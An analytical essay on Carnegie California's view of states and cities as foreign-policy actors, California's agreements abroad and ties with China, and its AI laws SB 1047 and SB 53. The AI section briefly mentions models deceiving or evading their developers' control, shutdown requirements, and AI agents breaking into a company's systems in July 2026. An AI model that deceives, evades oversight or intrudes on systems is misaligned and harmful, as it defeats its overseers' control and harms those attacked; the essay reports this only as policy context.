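# Carnegie California on states and cities as foreign-policy actors, and California's role in governing AI

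## Carnegie California and its case that states and cities conduct foreign policy

Carnegie California is the West Coast office and research programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy institute based in Washington, DC. It studies what American states and cities, especially California, do abroad. The US Constitution gives the federal government responsibility for foreign policy, but governors lead delegations to foreign capitals, mayors sign agreements with cities in Asia and Europe, and California's rules for cars or artificial intelligence can change what companies do elsewhere. The programme's writers treat all this as the state's own foreign policy. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so these views are their authors' own.

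The programme opened in 2023 under its founding director, Ian Klaus. He had been senior adviser for global cities at the State Department, a member of its Policy Planning Staff, and deputy US negotiator for Habitat III, the United Nations conference on cities in 2016. He later helped develop the Urban 20 and the Urban 7, groups through which cities press their views on the governments of the G20 and G7. Klaus includes institutions he helped build among his evidence of cities' standing. In his opening statement, the Carnegie Endowment's *New Director Spotlight* (2023), he called California a global actor and, on climate, a diplomatic actor in its own right. He also granted that the word "subnational" implies "a greater sovereign" above the state.

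The programme works on technology, trans-Pacific relationships, new forms of public participation in government, and what it calls subnational affairs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Subnational Affairs* page lists climate change, migration, artificial intelligence and industrial policy as topics under that last heading. The programme scheduled a conference called Prism for 14 and 15 October 2026 in Ojai, a small city north-west of Los Angeles. The Carnegie Endowment's announcement, *Prism* (2026), gives three core ideas: that creative and rigorous policy ideas can start outside national capitals, that state and local actors will help to develop and carry out new policies, and that good policy, backed by facts and good storytelling, can shape the future. Few people would dispute the first idea. The programme's case depends mainly on the second, which Klaus and the programme's manager, Marissa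 Jordan, defend most fully in their essay *Diplomacy in Crisis, Subnational Diplomacy Evolves* (2025).

### What counts as subnational diplomacy

Subnational diplomacy, which scholars also call paradiplomacy, means the dealings of states, provinces and cities with foreign governments, foreign cities and international bodies. It usually takes the form of a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement to cooperate that normally has no legal force. California signed one with Australia in August 2023 on climate change, critical minerals and clean energy. In 2024 the U.S. Conference of Mayors and the Truman Center, a policy institute, counted more than 1,600 international engagements by 166 American cities.

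Jordan and Klaus mark the boundary with national diplomacy by quoting Jon Temin and Max Bouchet, who pointed out in 2024 that governors and mayors cannot sign treaties or command the country's armed forces. This limits them to persuading, exchanging policy ideas, and making promises about things they already run, such as ports and building rules.

One way cities deal with the world is by joining city networks. C40 Cities, a climate network that began in London, has more than ninety members, which account for a quarter of global GDP and about 13 percent of the world's population, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). In *2023 Carnegie California Global Affairs Survey*, Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2023) count between 250 and 300 associations of cities worldwide, nearly half of which work across borders. Cities can also deal with foreign partners directly, as Los Angeles has done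 with Asian ports on cleaner shipping routes.

Trade promotion is harder to separate from subnational diplomacy. Mayor Todd Gloria of San Diego led a trade mission to South Korea to seek foreign investment. Mayor Jerry Dyer of Fresno went to Tokyo to learn about high-speed rail and the revival of city centres. Jordan and Klaus count both trips as diplomacy. It seems fairer to treat trade promotion as the part of subnational diplomacy that aims at sales and investment. A long list of trade missions is still weak evidence of a foreign policy, because chambers of commerce run them too.

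### The argument and its weak points

Jordan and Klaus start from the local effects of global problems. Climate change, migration and trade disputes affect people where they live, and sensible responses differ from place to place, so a mayor has a reason to speak about these matters abroad. In the *2025 Carnegie California Global Affairs Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), 77 percent of Californians said that international and domestic affairs were connected a great deal or a fair amount. But local effects alone do not show that states and cities conduct foreign policy, since world events also affect many people and companies that have no foreign policy.

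The argument also depends on cities and states having the means to act. California's economy would rank fourth or fifth in the world if it were a country (the programme's publications gave both positions in 2023). In 2015, around the Paris climate talks, 117 American mayors pledged to track climate risks and coordinate efforts to cut emissions and adapt. Jordan and Klaus cite a more recent example, Stargate, the $500 billion plan for AI data centres that the Trump administration announced with large technology companies. Its first American site is in Abilene, Texas, and they argue that even a national project of this size needs the cooperation of mayors and residents.

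C40 cities may produce a quarter of the world's output, but their mayors' control is limited to permits, local transport, building rules and a budget. An American state has far more power, including its own taxes, courts and regulators. The premise therefore holds better for California than for Fresno, and treating cities and states as one group obscures that difference.

National governments already court cities and states, which Jordan and Klaus take as a sign that cities and states matter. The Obama White House endorsed the mayors' pledge in 2015. China has invested in infrastructure in over 140 countries through its Belt and Road Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2013. Klaus and Simon Curtis argue in a 2024 book that transport corridors between cities are central to that strategy. Germany's 2023 strategy on China calls for coordination with the country's own states and towns,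 many of which have long-standing Chinese partners. The G7 set up a round table on local climate action the same year.

Courtship of this kind shows that national governments find cities useful, but it doesn't show whether cities have a foreign policy of their own. A government that finances a port in a foreign city may be using the city as a site, with little interest in its mayor's views on world affairs. Attention from a city's own national government can also turn into supervision. Australia requires its states and local governments to report their foreign arrangements to the national government, a rule that makes it an outlier among democracies, according to Pejic (2025) in *Will a second Trump presidency help or hinder relationships between local leaders?*.

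Jordan and Klaus's last and most ambitious claim is that local ties can outlast changes of national policy, so that cities and states "serve as a steady hand" when national governments are volatile. American cities set a precedent during Donald Trump's first term, when the United States left the Paris Agreement and they worked through their networks to reaffirm their own commitment to it. For the second term, Jordan and Klaus rely on a 2025 report by Kyle Jaros and Sara Newland, scholars of subnational relations with China, who found that city officials were deliberately keeping up their Chinese connections, including agreements between Los Angeles and the ports of Shanghai and Guangzhou. Some officials did so quietly where the economic case was strong but the politics looked bad.

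### What happened to the Subnational Diplomacy Unit

Recent events in Washington test this claim about durability. In October 2022 the State Department created a Subnational Diplomacy Unit to coordinate its work with mayors, governors and other local officials at home and abroad. Pejic reports that the unit paid for a symposium in Washington for national, state and local officials from nine countries. By late 2025 Jordan and Klaus were calling it "the former" unit and listing it among the federal offices that the Trump administration had dismantled or was dismantling. Fortune (2025) reported that the State Department had told Congress its wider reorganisation would affect more than 300 bureaus and offices. The administration also broke up USAID, the foreign aid agency, which had worked with an association of city managers since 1997 to send technical help to cities around the world.

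The closure of the unit, a federal office, shows that Washington's support for ties between cities can disappear within a year, but not that the ties themselves break when presidents change. An agreement that a port wants and pays for itself has a fair chance of surviving, while a project that relied on federal money or on introductions from American diplomats does not. Jordan and Klaus concede much of this when they write that city leaders practised diplomacy within an order that national governments and multilateral bodies had built and that those same powers are now dismantling.

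The closure also weakens the earlier argument that cities must be important because national governments court them. If that interest is evidence, the American government's loss of interest should count as some evidence against the cities' importance. Jordan and Klaus would answer that the administration still needs cities, as in Abilene. It does, but it can need a city's consent to a data centre without supporting the city's diplomacy.

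Elections also change local leadership. California chose a new governor in 2026, and governors do not have to maintain their predecessors' MOUs. Whether ties last depends partly on whether voters want them, and the programme itself has gathered the best evidence on what voters want.

### What Californians think

Klaus and his colleagues have published a survey of Californian adults every year since 2023. One of them, Mark Baldassare, also directs the Public Policy Institute of California's statewide survey. The polling company YouGov conducts the interviews each summer in English and Spanish. It selects respondents from a panel of volunteers to match the state's adults on gender, age, race and education, then weights the answers using past presidential votes and other factors. The samples were 1,500 people in 2023, 1,499 in 2024 and 1,600 in 2025, when the researchers added 100 people who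 had attended community college. They reported margins of error of 3.4 points in 2023 and 3.5 in 2025, but these are best read as a rough guide because a volunteer panel is not a random sample.

The main question on subnational diplomacy is whether California officials should pursue engagement with leaders from other nations, "including memorandums of understanding (MOUs), joint declarations, and policy exchanges". The table shows the answers and some related results, which Klaus and colleagues reported in 2025.

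| Share of Californian adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say California officials should pursue engagement with leaders of other nations | 33% | 34% | 42% |
| Say international and domestic affairs are connected a great deal or a fair amount | 70% | 81% | 77% |
| Say diplomacy, aid and development matter "a great deal" to US security and prosperity | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| Name climate change as the priority for state and local engagement abroad | 49% | 45% | 29% |
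| Name trade as that priority | 16% | 21% | 31% |

The top row is awkward for the programme, which holds up California as its leading example. In 2023 and 2024, about two-thirds of Californians answered "no" or "don't know" when asked whether their officials should deal with foreign leaders, even though large majorities think world affairs matter to life at home. Jordan and Klaus report the two-thirds figure plainly.

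Combining the "no" and "don't know" answers overstates opposition, so the result should not be read as a rejection. On a companion question about dealings with local leaders in other countries, Californians split evenly in 2023 and 2024 between support, opposition and uncertainty. When Klaus and colleagues asked in 2023 how US foreign-policy officials should treat the international efforts of California's local officials, only 11 percent favored discouraging them. More than 20 percent chose policy briefings, and a similar share chose administrative support.

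The wording of the questions also mattered a good deal. In 2023 half of Californians said that cities and states should have an active role in addressing global challenges, but only 38 percent wanted state officials to have a role in "the international affairs of the United States". For city and local officials, support fell to 26 percent, with 46 percent against. On the California effect, the spread of the state's rules beyond its borders, 48 percent were at least somewhat comfortable with California's laws influencing other parts of the United States, but only 40 percent with their influencing other countries.

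By 2025 the "two-thirds" figure was out of date. Support had risen by eight points to 42 percent, more than sampling error would easily explain, although 58 percent still did not say yes. The reason for the rise is less clear. Over the same year, the share of Californians who were at least somewhat concerned about a gap between US foreign policy and their own priorities rose from just under half to two-thirds, and concern that the federal government would punish the state rose from 12 to 35 percent. Support was also heavily partisan, with 61 percent of Democrats saying yes and 21 percent of Republicans. Some of the new supporters may have been objecting to the president, and could change their minds under one they liked better. A 2026 survey would have helped to settle this, but none had appeared by early December 2026. One may still be on the way, since the 2025 edition came out on 17 December.

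### What city halls report

The programme also has survey evidence from the officials who do the work. The University of Melbourne has surveyed city governments about their international activities every two years since 2018, and Carnegie joined as a partner for the 2024 round. *City Diplomacy in Response to Multiple Crises* (Pejic, Kling and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that round. Climate change ranked first, as a priority for 82 percent of cities, followed by economic development and trade at 39 percent and migration at 33 percent. *City Diplomacy in Times of Multiple Crises* (Epifanio, Leavesley and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 84 percent had a dedicated international office, with a median staff of ten. The share whose staff had training for the work had risen from 19 percent in 2018 to 57 percent.

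Jordan and Klaus particularly emphasize contact with national governments. In 2024, 69 percent of cities heard from their national government about their international work at least once every three months, compared with 59 percent in 2022. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Only 48 or 49 cities answered these questions in 2024, so one city changes the result by about two percentage points. About 33 cities reported regular contact that year, compared with about 35 of 59 in 2022, and the rise in the percentage could come entirely from a change in which cities replied. Cities with an international office are also the most likely to answer a survey about such offices.

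The survey's evidence on results is weaker still. Cities rated network membership as the activity that most affects local policy, and 60 percent said they had adapted policies from other cities. But the ratings are city governments' judgments of their own work, and 30 percent of cities do not measure the effects of their international work at all. Epifanio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence that cities benefit more from networks when they engage more deeply with them.

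Most cities also reported the gap in public awareness that the Californian surveys found. About 77 percent said they actively tell residents about their international work, yet almost 60 percent thought residents were often unaware of it and its benefits. Two years earlier, in the 2022 round, two-thirds of cities believed their residents understood why the work was important. The questions differ, so opinions may not have changed, but officials do not seem to have a firm idea of what their residents know.

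### Would involving residents earlier help?

Jordan and Klaus reply that local officials should "democratize their approach". Residents should help set priorities and identify foreign partners at the start, through deliberative methods in which members of the public discuss a question before officials decide it. California already has such a programme for domestic policy, called Engaged California. Jordan and Klaus expect early involvement to teach people about the benefits of foreign ties and win more support for them.

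This is a reasonable proposal for the Californians who answer "don't know", and probably a better one than more publicity, which most cities have already tried without much success. It offers less to those who answer "no". Some of them may understand subnational diplomacy and still think that mayors should focus on local matters, or that the country should speak with one voice, and a fair process has to leave them free to reach that conclusion. Jordan and Klaus cite no case in which deliberation about foreign ties raised support for those ties. Deliberation also usually involves a small part of the population, so most residents could remain as unaware as before. The proposal also fits badly with the quiet diplomacy towards China that Jordan and Klaus describe with some approval, because officials who keep a relationship out of sight because it looks bad can hardly ask residents to help design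 it.

California can still be said to have a foreign policy, since its governors signed agreements abroad when only a third of residents said they should. But the claim that such ties are durable is harder to defend, because a policy that few voters know about has few defenders when a new governor or mayor wants to save money.

City diplomats around the world focus mainly on climate change, but Californians' priorities for engagement abroad have shifted towards trade. In 2023, 49 percent named climate change as the priority and 16 percent named trade. By 2025 trade was slightly ahead, at 31 percent to 29. A governor who consulted residents first might therefore sign fewer climate agreements and more export deals.

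## California's ties across the Pacific and diplomacy with the technology industry

Many foreign governments come to California to engage with its technology companies. Diplomats call this tech diplomacy. In *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, a 2023 report based on 37 interviews with diplomats and company staff, Ittelson and Rauchbauer found that the term covers several relationships and has no settled definition. They use it to mean diplomacy with private technology companies on digital policy, new technologies and related foreign-policy concerns. Eugenio Garcia, Brazil's tech diplomat in San Francisco, also includes negotiations between states. The companies in the study excluded trade and investment promotion, which they regarded as ordinary diplomacy.

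California's role in this diplomacy depends on whom foreign governments deal with. A foreign government may talk to companies in Silicon Valley, lobby state legislators or a mayor, or sign an agreement with the governor. The state government need not be involved in the company meetings, so the presence of many diplomats in San Francisco does not by itself show that California has a foreign policy.

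### Diplomats who deal with companies

Denmark appointed the world's first tech ambassador in 2017, with offices in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. The ambassador's staff talk to companies about issues such as disinformation, privacy, digital taxes and responsible AI, hoping to influence how the technology develops. Denmark's strategy for 2021 to 2023 treated the largest companies' business models as a challenge to democracy that governments need to regulate. Companies told Ittelson and Rauchbauer that the Danish model worked partly because they had a single person to contact.

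France appointed a digital ambassador in 2018, and in 2023 Ittelson and Rauchbauer listed eight countries with tech ambassadors of some kind: Denmark, France, Australia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Canada, Mexico and Brazil. They also cite 63 foreign government bodies with a presence in the Bay Area, but that figure counts government offices in general, not tech envoys.

It is less clear what the envoys achieve. Companies complained that some local tech diplomats had little say in their own capitals, and some companies saw governments first of all as customers. Ittelson and Rauchbauer conclude that the discussions with global effect take place in New York, Geneva, Washington and Brussels, and that the pandemic made a local office less important. (The canton of Geneva was a partner in the report, which may have helped Geneva's place on the list.)

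Other governments come to Silicon Valley mainly to learn. Kushida (2023), who directs research on Japan for Carnegie's Asia Program, draws on two decades in the region in *Silicon Valley Revisited*. He writes that foreign officials and executives want to understand how its start-ups grow so that they can build something similar at home, and to see early which technologies might disrupt their own industries. His series explains the parts of the system, including venture capital, foreign talent, and how start-ups and large firms depend on each other. He warns that simply copying Silicon Valley fails because local conditions differ.

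Japanese companies run more than 80 innovation offices in the Bay Area, which Ittelson and Rauchbauer describe as the largest corporate presence of any country. The offices gather information, look for partners and invest. Japan's consulate general focuses on new technology, climate change and increasing the number of start-ups in Japan. Two agencies under Japan's economy ministry support its work.

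Hardly any of this requires meeting state officials. California indirectly influences what Japanese visitors come to see, through its public universities and through rules such as its mandate to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, which Kushida credits with creating opportunities for Silicon Valley companies.

### The European Union in Sacramento

In September 2022, the EU opened an office inside the Irish consulate in San Francisco under Gerard de Graaf, its senior digital envoy to the United States. Much of the office's work concerns companies and European law. On 16 January 2026, for example, it hosted a discussion of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, with the review site Yelp and the technology blog Techdirt.

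De Graaf also visited Sacramento in 2024 to discuss AI bills with several legislators, including Senator Scott Wiener and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It was at least the sixth trip there by him or other EU officials in two months, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. According to MLex's *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, he testified at a public hearing there that the EU wanted to set the global standard for AI regulation, as it had for privacy.

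In March 2024, the German Marshall Fund sent half of a twelve-member European Parliament delegation to Sacramento. The Fund reported that the EU office had arranged meetings with Assembly members and built relationships with state senators. California's executive branch had engaged with the office less. After the legislature passed an AI bill, Euractiv's *The Tech Brief* described the European Commission's collaboration with legislators as "direct" and "intensive".

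Some American critics disapproved of this. R Street, a free-market think tank, complained in *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores* that Wiener welcomed the EU office and then sponsored SB 1047, a bill with European-style controls, leaving American AI companies under pressure from both Brussels and Sacramento.

The contacts are well documented, but a senator's welcome for the EU office does not show that European officials shaped his bill. Both supporters and critics of the collaboration had reasons to make it sound important. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the EU had worked less with the executive branch than with the rest of the state government. The German Marshall Fund also concedes that California has less influence than Washington. Many of the states that passed privacy laws after California followed Virginia's model, which technology companies had influenced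 more, so a European idea that succeeds in Sacramento may still not spread to other states.

### What California signs

Newsom's administration had partners in 27 countries by August 2025, according to *California and Denmark sign new partnership on climate, technology efforts* (Governor of California, 2025). The Danish agreement is a useful test of California's own technology diplomacy because it covers emerging technologies, cyber resilience and government policy on technology, as well as green energy.

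The State of California's *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025) calls for Denmark's consulate in Silicon Valley and the governor's business office to write an action plan and meet at least once a year to review it. They may arrange visits, research projects and discussions of how to govern technology. The agreement creates no legal or financial obligations, and each side pays its own costs. It lasts five years, but either side can end it earlier by written notice and is asked to give 60 days' warning. AI appears only in the preamble, as one of the technologies both governments want to develop. KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech* reported that the new commercial and research ties would largely concern green energy.

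The Governor of California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with the United Kingdom goes slightly further. Newsom and the British energy secretary, Ed Miliband, signed it in London on 16 February. It lists AI among the subjects for research and academic cooperation, next to quantum technology and fusion. But the item comes under clean energy, and the British energy department and California's environmental agency are in charge. Neither is an obvious place to discuss the safety of AI models. This agreement also runs for five years without money or legal duties, and it does not require an annual meeting.

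Climate was the main subject of other agreements in 2026. The newest, with Mexico's environment ministry and Mexico City, date from 2 and 3 December and cover clean transport, methane, air quality and water, among other things (Governor of California, *California deepens its climate cooperation with Mexico through two new partnerships*, 2026). A memorandum with Queensland concentrates on farming and biotechnology (Governor of California, *California and the Australian state of Queensland ink new partnership*, 2026). California has put little about AI into its foreign agreements, even though so many of the leading AI companies are based there.

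Carnegie also covers the state's cities, in a nine-city study called *California's Global Cities* and a proposal for Los Angeles and African cities. Any such plan is limited by a mayor's narrower powers.

### China: students, technology and green industry

Carnegie's writers have their most detailed evidence on California's relationship with China. In *California x China*, Camacho and Sheehan (2025) trace that relationship through universities, information technology and green industry. They argue that Californians made most of the decisions about it in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, and that Washington has taken back much of that power over the past eight years. These Californians were often university administrators, investors and company founders, so the state government did not necessarily hold the power that Washington took back.

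The student figures come from the University of California, a public system that enrols about 35 percent of the state's Chinese students. Its Chinese enrolment rose from just over 4,000 in 2010 to more than 25,000 in 2019. Since then, enrolment trends for undergraduates and doctoral students have diverged.

| Chinese students at the University of California | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All undergraduates | 2019–2024 | −40% |
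| Undergraduates in business | 2019–2024 | −52% |
| Undergraduates in engineering | 2019–2024 | −52% |
| All PhD students | Past decade | +8% |
| PhD students in computer science | 2019–2023 | +43% |

These trends are the opposite of what federal policy would suggest. The first Trump administration's visa restrictions applied to graduate students in sensitive fields and exempted undergraduates. Camacho and Sheehan argue that many wealthy families saw an American bachelor's degree as desirable but optional, and lost interest when relations soured and the pandemic began. Doctoral students wanted to work at the frontier of their subject, so they put up with the visa trouble. In 2023, Chinese students made up 32 percent of the university's PhD candidates in computer science.

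The potential loss of tuition from the missing 7,600 undergraduates is estimated at over $380 million, or about $50,000 a student. The loss would be real only to the extent that the university could not fill their places with students who paid as much. Universities can recruit in other countries, help students with visa problems, or buy insurance against a fall in fees, as some public universities elsewhere have done. But they cannot issue visas, and neither they nor Washington can control what Chinese families want. Better research opportunities in China may also make doctoral students less interested in coming, even if visas become easier to get.

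Local interests can sometimes change federal policy. In 2018 Terry Branstad, a former governor of Iowa, reportedly persuaded Trump not to ban Chinese students altogether by arguing that small colleges in states like his would suffer. But Branstad was then US ambassador to China and made the argument in the Oval Office, an opportunity a sitting governor would not usually have had.

The American and Chinese technology industries developed closer ties from 2008 to 2018, although each sold little in the other's home market. China had blocked Google, Facebook and Twitter by 2010, but investors funded start-ups on both sides of the Pacific, Chinese companies opened laboratories in Silicon Valley, and researchers moved between the two countries. By 2022, more than a third of the top AI researchers working in the United States had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

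Investment was the easiest tie to cut. In 2018 Congress allowed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body that screens deals for security risks, to review foreign venture capital. Many leading Chinese funds closed their American offices or did much less business in the United States. Kushida found in 2023 that some Chinese capital was still arriving, but many start-ups considered it politically risky. Rules on American investment in Chinese technology followed in 2025.

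People and ideas in the United States and China have been harder to separate. Researchers in each country build on AI models that developers in the other release openly, and Camacho and Sheehan cite one investor's estimate that most American start-ups using open models now build on Chinese ones. California can fund universities and regulate products sold in the state, but it does not control investment screening or export rules, and it has no obvious way to influence how people use a model that anyone can download.

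The state has more options in green industry. China leads in batteries, electric vehicles and renewable energy, and Camacho and Sheehan want California to offer subsidies and access to its market in return for factories or shared technology, as China once did to catch up in other industries. Their best example is BYD, a Chinese maker of electric vehicles, which opened its first American factory in Lancaster, north of Los Angeles, in 2013. Governor Jerry Brown had helped make this possible on a trip to China, and Lancaster's mayor then courted the company.

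California's clean-vehicle subsidies cover nineteen of BYD's bus and truck models. In January 2025, Lancaster's city council approved an expansion of BYD's factory there that could produce 4,000 electric school buses a year, with the help of a $30 million state grant. The factory has trained hundreds of workers but has faced scrutiny over working conditions. The training is a benefit, but it falls short of what Camacho and Sheehan want, which is technology that American companies can use themselves.

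Repeating the BYD deal today would be difficult. CATL, the largest maker of electric-vehicle batteries, was reportedly planning American factories in 2022 but had not built them by 2025. It has licensed technology to Ford for a plant in Michigan and sold equipment to Tesla for one in Nevada. California could offer CATL grants and customers, but a deal would have to pass federal screening, and tariffs could change its finances at any time.

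### Are the agreements more than symbolic?

Newsom's trip to China in October 2023 is a good example for the sceptics. It produced five MOUs: with Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu province, Guangdong province and the National Development and Reform Commission, a central government body. The two sides also issued a declaration on cutting emissions and moving away from fossil fuels. State officials visited Shanghai and Hainan the following March and worked out more detailed plans. Camacho and Sheehan, who want this diplomacy to continue, still describe the tangible results of the MOUs as "somewhat unclear".

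A governor can also benefit politically from an agreement that nobody carries out. Fargo (2026), reporting on the British MOU for S&P Global, wrote that Newsom was setting himself up as a national climate champion and described him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028. In his announcements, Newsom repeatedly contrasts California's reliability with Trump's retreat from cooperation. The number of agreements signed is therefore a poor measure of success, although an agreement signed for political reasons can still have substance.

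The best evidence on the other side is the BYD factory that Brown's visit helped to produce, which is still expanding. But one factory in more than a decade is a modest result, and it came before relations with China deteriorated. A fairer test of the newer agreements would be whether the offices wrote their action plans and then changed anything because of them. The first annual meeting with Denmark, for instance, was due by August 2026.

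A more serious objection is that Beijing may use these ties for its own purposes. California's largest Chinese partner, the National Development and Reform Commission, is a national planning agency, and Chinese provinces answer to the central leadership far more than California answers to Washington. Beijing could therefore coordinate its side of the relationship and hope that Californian officials argue for friendlier policies at home. Camacho and Sheehan report that people in Washington thought Silicon Valley naive about how the Communist Party manipulated such ties. But their paper concentrates on what California can gain and does not examine whether Beijing has influenced the state's officials.

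There is firmer evidence that some ties have damaged national security. Camacho and Sheehan accept that technology theft took place, and that some researchers and companies strengthened Chinese capabilities later used against the United States or for deeply unethical purposes. They also think Washington overreached. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but prosecutors often dropped the most serious charges in its high-profile cases. Most Chinese students who earn doctorates in the United States build their careers there, which weakens the claim that they come mainly to take knowledge home.

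Almost all of this evidence concerns laboratories, students and investors, so it has little bearing on MOUs on air quality or methane, which carry less obvious security risks. The BYD grant is harder to defend on those grounds, because California is using public money to support a Chinese manufacturer in an industry that Washington increasingly treats as a security matter.

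## Why Carnegie California's writers see states as leading AI regulators

California influences AI mainly through its own laws, which it can enforce in court, unlike its agreements abroad. Scott Kohler's *Technology Federalism* (2025) is Carnegie California's fullest account of why state laws matter. Kohler, a nonresident scholar at the programme, calls the states "regulators of first resort" because they act first when a new technology causes problems and Congress is slow to legislate. They do so either alone or through networks of officials who work together across state lines.

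States set a precedent by regulating some uses of AI through privacy laws before they passed laws specifically about AI. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and by early 2025 at least nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws. Most of these also regulate automated decisions with serious consequences, such as whether someone gets a loan, a home or a job. Companies often have to tell people about such systems, assess their effects and let people opt out. These rules resemble part of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

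The AI laws and programmes that Kohler surveys have very different aims. Maryland, Massachusetts and Rhode Island set up bodies to study AI. Utah requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human if a user asks, and temporarily relaxes some rules for companies testing products. Florida requires a notice on certain political advertisements that use AI to show a real person doing something they never did. New York is spending $400 million on a computing centre for public-interest research.

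Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It imposed a duty of care on companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people, and gave people a right to appeal those decisions to a human. The law was modeled on a Connecticut bill that grew out of an effort by more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states. The Connecticut bill then failed because the governor threatened to veto it. California is the largest state in this movement, but other states sometimes draft AI laws before it does.

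Kohler concludes that technology federalism is "neither wholly good nor bad", but is for now an essential part of American policy. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the discrimination law while warning that it could overburden companies and add to the inconsistent rules across states. That cost is real, but Congress had passed no equivalent, and in 2025 it also dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Kohler's conclusion is hard to dispute, partly because it leaves open which AI problems states should handle. That depends a good deal on whether a state's rule affects only that state.

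### How one state's rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in the 1990s for the spread of the state's rules, with car emissions as the main example. The legal scholar Anu Bradford's term "Brussels effect" describes the same process for European Union rules. Companies may follow a strict rule everywhere because that is cheaper than running two systems, or other governments may copy it.

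Companies follow a state's rule everywhere only if making different versions for different places is expensive. Even carmakers sold separate versions in California and in the other states for years.

Frontier AI models are harder to divide by state. A developer trains a model once and then offers it to customers in many places. Kohler put the cost of training some models at around $100 million or more. If California required a safety measure during training, no developer would train a second model without it for Nevada, so the requirement would affect every user of the model.

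Rules about how a chatbot treats its users are easier to confine to one state than rules about how a model is developed. A company can show Utah's disclosure only to people in Utah. It may show the notice everywhere for simplicity, but that is a business decision it can easily reverse. The California effect should therefore be strongest for duties on development and weakest for duties on use. Development duties are also more controversial because their effects reach beyond the state, so legislators are deciding something for people who cannot vote for them.

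### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers. Kohler (2024) pointed out in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that it dealt with the development of models, while most other state AI laws dealt with their outputs. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a computing threshold. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass-casualty attacks, and keep the ability to shut down models they controlled. They would also have needed an annual outside audit.

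Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. OpenAI added that weapons risks were a matter for the federal government. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that developers would not build on open models that someone else might shut down. Anthropic gave the bill measured support after the legislature adopted some of the company's amendments, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called it a bare minimum.

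Much of this disagreement was about whether catastrophic risks were real enough to justify a law. Representative Zoe Lofgren called them hypothetical. That objection is weaker now because AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, although the attack was far from a catastrophe.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous. But he disagreed that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

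He then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Ian Klaus helped write their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). Swift (2025), in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, writes that it sets out eight principles, including independent assessment of possible harms and more openness about how companies design and train models. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted policy to draw on modelling and simulation as well as past events, so that governments need not wait for a disaster to have evidence. They called the approach "trust but verify".

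Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The table compares it with the bill he had vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over $100 million in training costs, plus a computing threshold | Over 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties also require over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
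| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

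A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company tests for such risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft, but the company chooses the methods. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law also stops cities and counties from making new rules on the same risks.

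The reporting duty is narrower than one would expect from the deadlines. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that companies must report an incident only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception by a model that materially raises catastrophic risk. They work in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs programme, which is separate from Carnegie California. Earlier drafts of SB 53 set a lower bar for reporting and required audits for some systems. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the frameworks as including independent assessments, but the final law only requires companies to explain how they use outside evaluators.

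In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), criticises late amendments that narrowed whistleblower protections. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may not qualify.

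### Does the leverage come from the companies or the customers?

Singer and Phillips-Robins say California's influence comes from the AI companies based there. They think only California and the federal government have this much power to impose binding rules on frontier developers. According to Newsom, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state.

SB 53's main duties, however, depend on computing power and revenue, regardless of where a company has its head office. Amazon is based in Seattle, but it would have to publish a framework if it trained a model above the threshold. Amazon's large business in California would be enough for the state to enforce this, because writing the document would cost the company far less than leaving the market.

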